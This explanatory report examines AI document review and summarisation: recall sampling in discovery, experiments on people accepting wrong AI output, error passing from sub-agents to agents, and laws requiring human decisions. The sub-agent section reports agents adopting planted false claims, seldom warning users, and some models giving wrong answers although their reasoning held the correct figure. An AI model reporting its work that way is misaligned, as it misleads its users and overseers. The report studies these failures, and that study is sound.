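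The 3% limit is less strict than it sounds. In the invented lawsuit, it would allow 27,000 relevant documents among the 900,000 discards, so recall could be as low as 53% without breaking the agreement. A party that cares about completeness should also negotiate a minimum recall. The agreed protocol in *EEOC v. Tesla*, quoted in TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc.*, is better in this respect because it requires a statistically sound method for measuring recall.

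### How far sampling helps with summaries

The property firm with 2,000 leases can use the same kind of sample. Suppose the agent flags 300 leases as ones the firm can end early, and a lawyer reads a random 300 of the other 1,700. If none of them qualifies, she can use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, dividing 3 by the number of leases she has read to get 1%. She can then be 95% confident that the agent missed no more than about 17 leases. Reading the sample takes 150 hours, compared with 850 for all 1,700.

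This works because "can the firm end this lease early?" has a yes-or-no answer once someone has defined "early". The sentences in a summary of a long document can't each be checked against such an answer. Cameron notes that the Redgrave study tested only labels, although the same software also writes summaries and chronologies that lawyers already rely on in live cases. In discovery, the opposing lawyer also receives the documents the software selects and reads their actual words, whereas the reader of a summary may see only the model's version.

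One way to measure a summary's recall is to write a checklist of facts from the source record and count how many the summary contains. *Gavel* (2026) did this for AI summaries of legal cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 67% precision and 55% recall, and its recall fell from 64% for the shortest cases to 48% for the longest. Claude Sonnet 4's recall fell from 63% to 42%. Both models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The method takes a lot of work because someone has to write or check each list. An organisation could apply it to a random sample of its summaries to estimate the average recall of the rest.

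Sampling passages instead of whole documents would be cheaper but less reliable, because the meaning of one passage can depend on another. Lawyers have the same problem with email. The reply "yes, go ahead" may be the most important document in the case but look irrelevant without the message before it.

### The one document that decides the case

Recall counts every relevant document equally, but, as with missed contract clauses, the harm depends on which documents are missing as well as how many. Of the 3,600 documents that the invented review probably missed, 3,599 might be routine meeting invitations and one an engineer's warning that a product was dangerous. The chance that the sample of 1,500 contains that warning is 1 in 600. If it doesn't, the estimated recall will be the same as if the warning did not exist.

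Enlarging the sample is inefficient, because the lawyers would have to read half of the discarded documents to have an even chance of finding the warning. They would do better to search for it deliberately, for example by reading everything the engineers wrote in the month before an accident, however the software ranked it. A reviewer who knows the case only from an AI summary may not know enough about the dispute to choose that month and those people.

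An opponent often has that knowledge. Someone injured by the product has a strong reason to ask why the company produced no emails from its chief engineer, and may have a former employee who remembers the warning. Most internal reviews have no such opponent. If the property firm overlooks its right to end an expensive lease, the landlord gains from the mistake and has no reason to mention it.

A firm can give that job to a colleague who did not choose or configure the agent, and let that colleague see the search terms and prompts, choose which discarded documents to open, and require a new search. The best candidate is someone whom an omission would hurt, such as the manager whose budget covers the rent. The person who approves the list could also sign a statement, modelled on Rule 26(g), of what the agent searched, how many discarded documents people read, and what they found. Unlike a lawyer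 in court, the signer would face no penalty for a careless signature unless the firm created one.

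## Experiments on reviewers who trust a wrong summary

A law firm can check a sample of discarded documents to see how often its software misses something, but this doesn't measure how often its lawyers would accept a wrong summary. To measure that, researchers have to know where the errors are, so they usually plant them. Most experiments with planted errors used puzzles, diagnoses or X-ray images. Only two of those discussed here had people work from an AI summary of a text.

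### Summaries that were wrong or slanted

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people recruited at two universities to summarise a 700-word scientific article within 15 minutes, with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include 11 errors and defend them if challenged. For example, the article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, but the chatbot was to say that it flushes out cells. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the 11 errors that remained in a participant's own summary.

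The researchers also recorded how people scrolled, typed and copied. Some participants scrolled steadily through the article before doing anything else, which nobody in the groups with high over-reliance did. People who kept many errors tended to move through the page quickly and paste in long passages at the end, while those who kept few errors edited individual words. In a separate task, ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, some participants hesitated and questioned the chatbot but then accepted its wrong answer. Asking a document agent whether it is sure may therefore be a poor substitute for opening the source record.

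These are correlations, and careful people may both read first and check more, in which case making a careless person read first would help less. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot or risk lower pay, which probably increased reliance. On the other hand, reading 700 words takes about three minutes, so checking was far easier than it would be with a 50-page interview transcript.

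A summary can also mislead people by changing the emphasis, without stating anything false. In an experiment with 70 people, those who read a chatbot's summary of a product review said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*. UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, gives this as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 62% more likely.

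In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, the same researchers (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often summaries change the tone of a text. Four small or older models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and another model classified each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's tone differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo made that change in 7.4% of cases and made a neutral or negative review positive in 4%. The buying experiment shows how strongly a favourable slant can influence readers, but such a slant was uncommon in the larger test.

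### Wrong answers to diagnoses and puzzles

The other experiments tested related tasks, in which the AI proposes an answer instead of summarising a document. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

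Physicians with the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with the unaltered ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Because some did not consult it and only half the cases contained an error, the average probably understates the harm to a physician who read a wrong recommendation. The trial cannot show whether physicians would do better with no AI than with one that is often wrong, because no group worked without AI.

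Experienced specialists can make the same mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A reviewer who has seen months of sound summaries has had much longer to build up trust.

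Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested this with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5. Some participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

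In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the assistant raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

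In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. The table shows the share of puzzles solved. Frequent users are people who opened the assistant at least twice.

| Condition | Without the assistant | Frequent users, assistant right | Frequent users, assistant wrong |
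|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy in every column, but the evidence that it makes people accept more wrong answers is mixed. In the second experiment, people who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the time limit and 74.6% without it. But when Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found that surrender was more likely under time pressure.

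The puzzles differ from document review in ways that could make people either more or less likely to accept a wrong answer. The assistant was wrong about half the time, always with an answer that already seemed right, and the participants had no professional duty to check. But a puzzle contains everything needed to check the answer, whereas long files are harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

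### When a check is worth the time

Checking less as a tool improves can be a sensible use of time. Aghion and Tirole's theory of formal and real authority contains a condition for this. Suppose a superior gains B if she studies the options and finds the best one herself. Her adviser is well informed with probability e. If she follows an informed adviser, she gets a share a of B, which is close to 1 when they have nearly the same aims. Without looking into the matter herself, she can expect e × a × B, so her gain from looking is:

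B × (1 − e × a)

She gains less from looking when the adviser is better informed and more closely aligned. If e is 0.5 and a is 0.8, she gains 60% of B by looking. If both are 0.95, she gains only about 10%, and she will look only if that takes little effort.

In this theory, an adviser who has learned nothing makes no proposal. But a document agent may produce a fluent summary even if it has missed the important clause, so its reviewer also needs to consider how often its summaries are wrong.

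Suppose checking one of an agent's summaries takes 30 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each error that nobody catches adds 10 hours of work later. If p is the share of summaries with an error, a check saves an average of 8p hours (p × 0.8 × 10), which is more than the 30 minutes it takes only if p is above 6.25%. At an error rate of 5%, a check takes 30 minutes and saves an average of 24, so a reviewer who wants to save time would not check any summaries.

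| | 8% wrong, all checked | 5% wrong, none checked | 5% wrong, all checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the summaries | 800 | 500 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 640 | 0 | 400 |
| Errors left | 160 | 500 | 100 |
| Hours spent checking | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Hours lost to remaining errors | 1,600 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Total hours | 6,600 | 5,000 | 6,000 |

When the tool's error rate falls from 8% to 5%, checking is no longer worthwhile, so the number of errors that get through roughly triples, from 160 to 500. The firm still saves 1,600 hours overall. Any assessment of the better tool therefore has to count both the additional errors and the hours saved.

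Dell'Acqua found a similar pattern among people in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. This task, too, is only related to reviewing summaries, but the result suggests that a firm cannot predict the quality of its decisions from the quality of its software alone.

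The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. If she has stopped checking, she cannot tell if a software update has raised it from 5% to 15%. The calculation treats all files alike, too. Suppose that 1,000 long and unusual files contain 200 of the 500 errors. Checking only those files takes 500 hours and catches 160 errors, which would otherwise have taken up 1,600 hours. The total falls to 3,900 hours, less than in any column of the table.

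### When someone else bears the loss

The threshold of 6.25% applies to a reviewer who bears the whole loss from an error. In general, the threshold is the time a check takes, divided by the product of the share of errors it finds and the loss to whoever decides whether to check. If the reviewer loses only one of the 10 hours, because another department does the rest of the repair work, her threshold is 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 1), or 62.5%, so she would not check even if half the summaries were wrong.

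The gap is larger when an outsider bears the loss. Suppose an error causes an applicant the equivalent of 100 hours in lost income and legal work, and takes up one hour of the reviewer's time. If we count everyone's losses, checking is worthwhile once about 0.6% of summaries are wrong. At a 5% error rate, checking all 10,000 summaries would take 5,000 hours and save the applicants the equivalent of 40,000. But the reviewer would still gain nothing, and if her manager measures her on the number of cases she closes, each check would make her performance look worse.

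An asylum caseworker and a court attorney reviewing a debt claim are both in this position. They may care a great deal about the people concerned, which in the formula means counting part of the loss as their own. An organisation can rely on that to some extent, but a department that wants its staff to check has to include the 30 minutes in their workload. If it doesn't, it has decided for them that they won't check, even if its guidance tells them to read every document.

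### Citations and explanations

Source citations help mainly by making checks quicker. If a reviewer can check the cited passages in 3 minutes instead of 30 and still finds 80% of errors, the threshold in the first example falls from 6.25% to about 0.6%. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered factual questions with a model's help. Links to sources made them rely more on its correct answers and less on its incorrect ones. This is consistent with the debt-file trial, where students made fewer errors with an assistant that cited its sources.

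Explanations performed worse, increasing people's reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the 2025 experiment, however, people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. A document agent would therefore probably help a reviewer more by showing the contradictions it finds in a file than by producing a smooth account.

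Citations do little to help reviewers find omissions. If 250 of the 500 errors are omissions, a reviewer who follows every citation might catch 200 of the other 250 and leave 300 errors, most of them omissions. Software that searches for missing facts can also make omissions easier to find. Lin and colleagues' detector screens a summary of a hospital stay in under 20 seconds for between 3 and 13 cents. It found about 70% more clinician-confirmed omissions than a method that used a language model throughout. A clinician still has to decide which of the highlighted sentences matter.

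### Deciding first, test errors, random readings and warnings

A reviewer who reads the file and forms a provisional view before opening the summary can compare the two. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but they did not randomly assign anyone to read first. They also cite earlier research in which forcing people to think before accepting AI advice tired them and risked making them reject good advice. Reading first also gives up most of the time the summary saves. A quicker method, which none of these experiments tested, would have the reviewer write down which facts would change her decision before opening the summary, and then look for those facts in the file.

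An organisation can also plant errors and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Some airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The closest evidence is Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which payment and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed correct answers more often (92.2% of the time, up from 87.6%), so they had not simply become more suspicious. They still accepted most of the wrong answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of payment and feedback.

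In the example with 10,000 files, planting test errors in another 500 summaries would raise the error rate to about 10%. If the firm counts each missed test error against the reviewer as heavily as a loss of 10 hours, a check is worth 48 minutes to her and takes 30. She then checks everything and catches 400 of the 500 real errors. The checks take 5,000 hours and save the firm 4,000, so planting errors makes sense only if the real errors also harm people outside the firm, as in the asylum and debt cases. The test errors should include omissions, and someone must correct them all before the decision takes effect.

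Random full readings, in which a second person compares a summary with the whole file, let the firm estimate its error rate, but it needs many of them. If 15 of 300 summaries are wrong, the true rate probably lies between about 3% and 8%, so the firm still can't tell whether it is above the 6.25% threshold. Random readings also give reviewers only a weak incentive to check. Suppose a colleague rereads one file in ten, and the reviewer otherwise loses nothing when she misses an error. At a 5% error rate, the penalty for each error found this way would have to be equivalent to losing 125 hours before checking became worthwhile for her. No experiment discussed here measured how random readings change reviewers' behaviour.

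General warnings and training appear to offer limited protection, since the physicians in the 2025 trial had just spent 20 hours learning about AI's weaknesses. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. More specific warnings worked better in a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

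That result is encouraging, although it is unclear from the trial which of the two cues helped. A traffic light on a summary would also be only as reliable as the models that set it, and Fox and colleagues found that automated checkers are poor at detecting missing facts. If a summary with an omission got a green light, the reviewer would have one more reason not to open the file.

### Errors that pass from sub-agent to agent

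A document agent that assigns files to sub-agents must, like a reviewer, decide whether to believe their summaries. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models as the main agent. Each model had to summarise three documents, which were research papers or nineteenth-century novels. For each document it could call a sub-agent, which returned a five-sentence summary without the source text. The researchers replaced one main claim in the summary with a false one. For example, one summary stated that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a technique called convolution, when its defining feature is a different technique, attention.

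The false claim appeared in the main agent's final answer 40.1% of the time. This happened more often with papers published after the models were trained than with older ones, probably because the training data contained less about the newer papers. It is likely to contain no more about a company's leases than about those papers.

In the other 60% of cases, the main agent may have dropped the false claim by chance while condensing three summaries, rather than because it detected the error. In a second test, which is more informative about decisions, the agent had to answer questions about long documents using a sub-agent's report. It adopted the false claim 94.7% of the time, and still did so 91.9% of the time on questions that the models had answered correctly without a sub-agent. The main agent is therefore a very weak check when the answer depends on the false claim.

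The reader of an agent's final answer seldom learns that anything was in doubt. Yang and colleagues also planted errors in the results of web searches and calculations. When agents adopted this false content, only 4.2% of their final answers contained a warning, and most of those came from one model, Muse Glimmer. In some runs, the agent's recorded reasoning contained the correct figure but its answer gave the wrong one. Two Qwen models did this in 64% and 73% of the calculations where they adopted a false result.

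Most of the 14 models were smaller than the leading ones. In an additional search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the false result about half the time. Yang and colleagues did not run the sub-agent test on these four models, so it is unknown how often they would adopt a false result from a summary.

The fixes the researchers tried had modest effects. Across six models, telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced how often they adopted sub-agents' false claims from 39.0% to 35.2%, without lowering accuracy when the summaries were correct. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge reduced the rate to 29.3%, but accuracy with correct summaries fell from 68.1% to 63.7%. Labelling search results as unreliable lowered the adoption of false ones only from 75.4% to 70.3%, and further training brought small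 or inconsistent gains.

Suppose a sub-agent misreads a lease and reports that the tenant can end it early, when only the landlord can. The main agent adds the lease to its list of 300, and the property director sees the total. If she compares the list with the sub-agents' reports, the two will match, because the list repeats the sub-agent's mistake. Citations therefore have to lead back to the lease, and anyone who rereads a sample of files has to compare the final report with the leases instead of checking each step separately.

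Yang and colleagues tested planted false claims but not omissions. If a sub-agent leaves out the condition about unpaid rent, the main agent receives no conflicting information, so an instruction to verify conflicts will not help. The firm could have two sub-agents, built on different models, read each of the most expensive leases and send every disagreement to a lawyer. That would catch a condition that only one of them missed, and the lawyer would open the lease before the main agent had condensed it.

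## Laws that require a person to decide

Some laws require a person, not software alone, to decide certain matters about individuals, such as whether they get a loan, asylum or medical treatment. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that having a person in the process is not enough, so the effect of these laws depends largely on what they accept as a person's decision. These laws hardly affect the firm with 2,000 leases, at least if its landlords are companies, so it can approve whatever its document agent reports.

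### A credit score that counted as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA gave her her credit score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, and OQ went to court.

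Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may take such a decision only if:

- it needs to do so to enter into or perform a contract with the person
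- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself be the decision under Article 22. It reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score, and SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score significantly affected the applicant. If the lender's refusal had been the only decision, an employee's part in it might have taken the case outside Article 22.

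SCHUFA's position would have left OQ with nobody to explain the score. The agency would not have had to explain it, because it would not have counted as the decision-maker, and a bank generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores. The court therefore refused to treat the score as only a preparatory act. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency then has to comply with Article 22, as well as the lender.

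Article 22 may soon change. The European Commission proposed new wording in 2025 as part of a wider simplification of data-protection law, and EU member governments have since agreed their position on the package, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

### Whether a written summary could be treated like a score

Suppose an asylum office in an EU country gives a caseworker a one-page AI summary, and she refuses the claim without opening the transcript. The applicant could argue that the summary was the decision, because software wrote it without human help and the caseworker relied on it completely. The gap in protection that worried the court also exists here, because she cannot explain why the summary leaves out an arrest she never read about. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* gives the judgment a broad reading, in which it was enough that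 bank staff followed the score for almost all credit decisions, even if they were involved.

The office could reply that a summary doesn't indicate an outcome. Two caseworkers can read the same accurate summary and reach opposite decisions, whereas a low score meant refusal. The preamble to the GDPR describes automated decisions as ones that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, such as their reliability or behaviour, and a plain account of what an applicant said doesn't evaluate her. The explanation gap is also smaller if the office runs the tool itself, because the applicant can ask the office both how it produced the summary and why it refused her.

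The office probably has the better argument if the summary is plain, and the applicant probably does if it contains judgements. A summary that describes her account as "inconsistent" or the evidence as "weak" works much like a low score. A label such as "Not Satisfied" in the debt-collection trial does too, though that trial took place in California, where the GDPR would not normally apply.

A court would still need to know how strongly caseworkers rely on the summary. Frequent agreement with it is weak evidence of reliance. In the debt-collection trial, the assistant and the students working alone were both usually right, so they would often have agreed even if the students had never seen its answers. A more informative test would give two groups of caseworkers the same closed case, with the arrest included in only one group's summary. If 60% of the first group would grant asylum but only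 30% of the second, the summary is determining many of the outcomes.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Whoever assesses this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles, 22A to 22D, took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. She describes them as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

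An organisation that takes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must tell the person affected and let them give their views, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions, remain unlawful unless the person explicitly consents or the organisation meets narrow conditions, including a substantial public interest.

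Because asylum files contain so much sensitive data, the Home Office would have to show that it met those conditions if a court found that a caseworker's involvement was not meaningful. If her involvement is meaningful, none of the four safeguards applies, and the applicant has no right under these articles to know about the AI. The department therefore has a strong reason to describe the caseworker's role generously. An applicant whose caseworker only skims the summary is worse off than one whose case is openly decided by software, because the second applicant at least learns that she can ask for a person.

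The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) includes new content on how organisations can tell whether the rules apply to them. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*, the regulator proposes a broad meaning for "decision", so a summary that reaches a conclusion about someone might count. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

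The reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to the summary of the regulator's expectations of employers in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Under the ICO's older guidance on AI, she should also be competent enough to go against a recommendation. The Act sets no minimum time for a review, but she needs enough time to use her authority. A caseworker with 15 minutes for a 50-page transcript has the power to disagree with the summary, but little chance of finding out when she should.

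After dealing with more than 30 employers, the regulator found that they often fell short of these standards by relying solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The finding does not show how common the problem is, because the employers were not a random sample. But the old Article 22 already required something similar, so a rule about meaningful involvement can evidently exist for years without changing what people do.

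### The EU AI Act and tools that only prepare a decision

The EU's AI Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, including helping authorities examine asylum claims and helping judges research and interpret facts and law. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

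Awareness alone is a weak protection. In the 2025 diagnosis trial, wrong recommendations lowered the physicians' scores despite their training. The duties about authority and design are more promising because an organisation can act on them, for example by adding source citations or allowing more time per case.

Article 6(3) exempts some listed uses from these duties. One of its four exceptions covers a tool that performs "a preparatory task" before a person's assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this exception. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider cannot obtain the exception simply by requiring a person to approve the output. The tool must not materially influence the decision, and it must not profile anyone.

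The table applies the draft guidelines to tools for asylum files.

| What the tool does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts documents into fixed folders | Exempt | It does not rank or leave out anything |
| Writes a neutral summary of an interview | Exempt | It prepares the file without suggesting an outcome |
| Highlights word-for-word differences between two statements | Exempt | It does not judge whether they matter |
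| Labels those differences as credibility concerns | High-risk | It evaluates the applicant's evidence |
| Links the applicant's statements to the legal test for asylum | High-risk | It begins the caseworker's own assessment |
| Corrects the grammar of a finished decision | Exempt | A person has already decided |

A tool like the Home Office's interview summariser would therefore probably be exempt in an EU country, provided its summaries are neutral. But it is hard to say what makes a summary neutral. In a visa example, the European Commission says that an exempt sorting tool must not hide documents or label them "useful" or "less useful". Any tool that reduces 50 pages to one has to separate useful statements from less useful ones. The guidelines also classify a tool as high-risk if it uses the substance of a live case to prioritise issues, and a summary prioritises whatever it includes.

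These passages can be reconciled if "neutral" means that the selection of statements favours neither outcome. Suppose a tool keeps 90% of the statements that cast doubt on applicants' claims but only 60% of those that support them. Its summaries would make applicants look less believable, even if every sentence were accurate and none mentioned credibility. A provider can discover this only by comparing summaries with transcripts. The provider decides whether the exception applies, under the supervision of national authorities, but its description of the summaries as neutral is not evidence that they are.

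The exception is also harder to claim for a document agent than for a simple summariser. The European Commission treats components that together materially influence a decision as one system, expressly including agents that work through linked actions. An agent might transcribe the interview, summarise it, search the country reports and list weak points in the claim. The summary alone might be exempt, but the agent as a whole would be high-risk, even if the work were divided among sub-agents.

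Under the draft guidelines, a tool that courts use to search the evidence or reconstruct a timeline from it is not high-risk. A tool that identifies and summarises the relevant legal aspects of a case is likely to be high-risk. If EU law applied to the UK's immigration judges, the timeline their Copilot tool produces would probably not be high-risk, but its list of disputed issues might well be. Checking a finished draft for facts the judge has not addressed could qualify for a separate exception for improving completed human work.

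These distinctions reflect how directly a tool influences an outcome, which is a reasonable way to limit the burden of regulation, but not how easily a person can spot the tool's mistakes. A caseworker can see and question the label "credibility concern", but she can't tell from a neutral summary that it left out an arrest. The provider of that summary may have no duty to help her guard against automation bias.

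An amending regulation postponed the duties for the listed uses until 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission says that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. An asylum office could therefore introduce a high-risk tool in 2027 and use it for more than two years before these duties applied.

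Under the draft guidelines, a company that presents a general chatbot as suitable for almost anything cannot keep it out of the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. An organisation that turns such a chatbot into a tool for a high-risk use can itself take on the provider's duties.

### Doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim

A case from American health insurance shows how little a required human review can involve. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna. The software flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. A company doctor then signed off on the denials in batches. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average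 of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each, they would have needed 25,000 hours. Cigna could save that time only because its process did not include opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests and procedures, and that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI. Because the review took place after treatment, Cigna said, it did not deny anyone care. This answers part of the criticism, but a patient with an unexpected bill still had an interest in a doctor reading her file. If the software only matched codes, there was even more reason for a person to look at the unusual cases.

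Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others go ahead. The health plan's terms gave decisions on medical necessity to a medical director, and the judge found that letting an algorithm make those decisions, as the patients alleged, would conflict with that wording. At this stage a court assumes the patients' account is true, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done.

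California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120), passed in 2024, took effect in January 2025. It bars AI, algorithms and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that judgement, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers reviews before, during and after treatment, so Cigna's points about timing and simple technology would not exempt a system like PxDx. It does not apply to many plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance rules.

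The law lets software approve claims without a doctor, so doctors' time goes to the decisions that can hurt patients. The UK's rule for law-enforcement bodies, headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) and amended in 2025, similarly covers only decisions with an adverse effect. A court reviewing debt claims could let software reject claims but require a person to approve them, since approval hurts the defendant.

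California sets no minimum review time, and a minimum would be a poor test anyway. An insurer could have a document agent reduce a 400-page medical record to one page and give its doctor four minutes to read it. She would spend 200 times as long on the claim as Cigna's doctors did, but if the summary left out a failed earlier treatment, she, like them, would deny the claim because she did not know about it. It is an open question whether reading a summary counts as considering the patient's medical history. The Australian High Court held that ministers can rely on a summary only if it contains the material facts, and that would be a sensible rule for doctors too.

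### Whether these laws blame people who have no control

Critics argue that requiring human review can protect a system at the reviewer's expense. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blame for a failure falls on the nearest human operator, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to handle an unfamiliar situation. Much of the blame fell on the pilots.

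A caseworker who misses an arrest because of a faulty summary is in a similar position. She did not choose the model, write its instructions or set her monthly target, but her name is on the refusal. Under the GDPR, the organisation answers for breaches, and the AI Act's oversight duties apply to providers and the organisations that use their systems. The pressure on her comes more from disciplinary procedures, newspaper reports and professional licences. California's law may increase that pressure for doctors, because it allows only them to deny care but gives them no right to a manageable number of claims.

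In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests people do badly. He argues that the policies also make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. The Home Office defends its summaries this way. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show with evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

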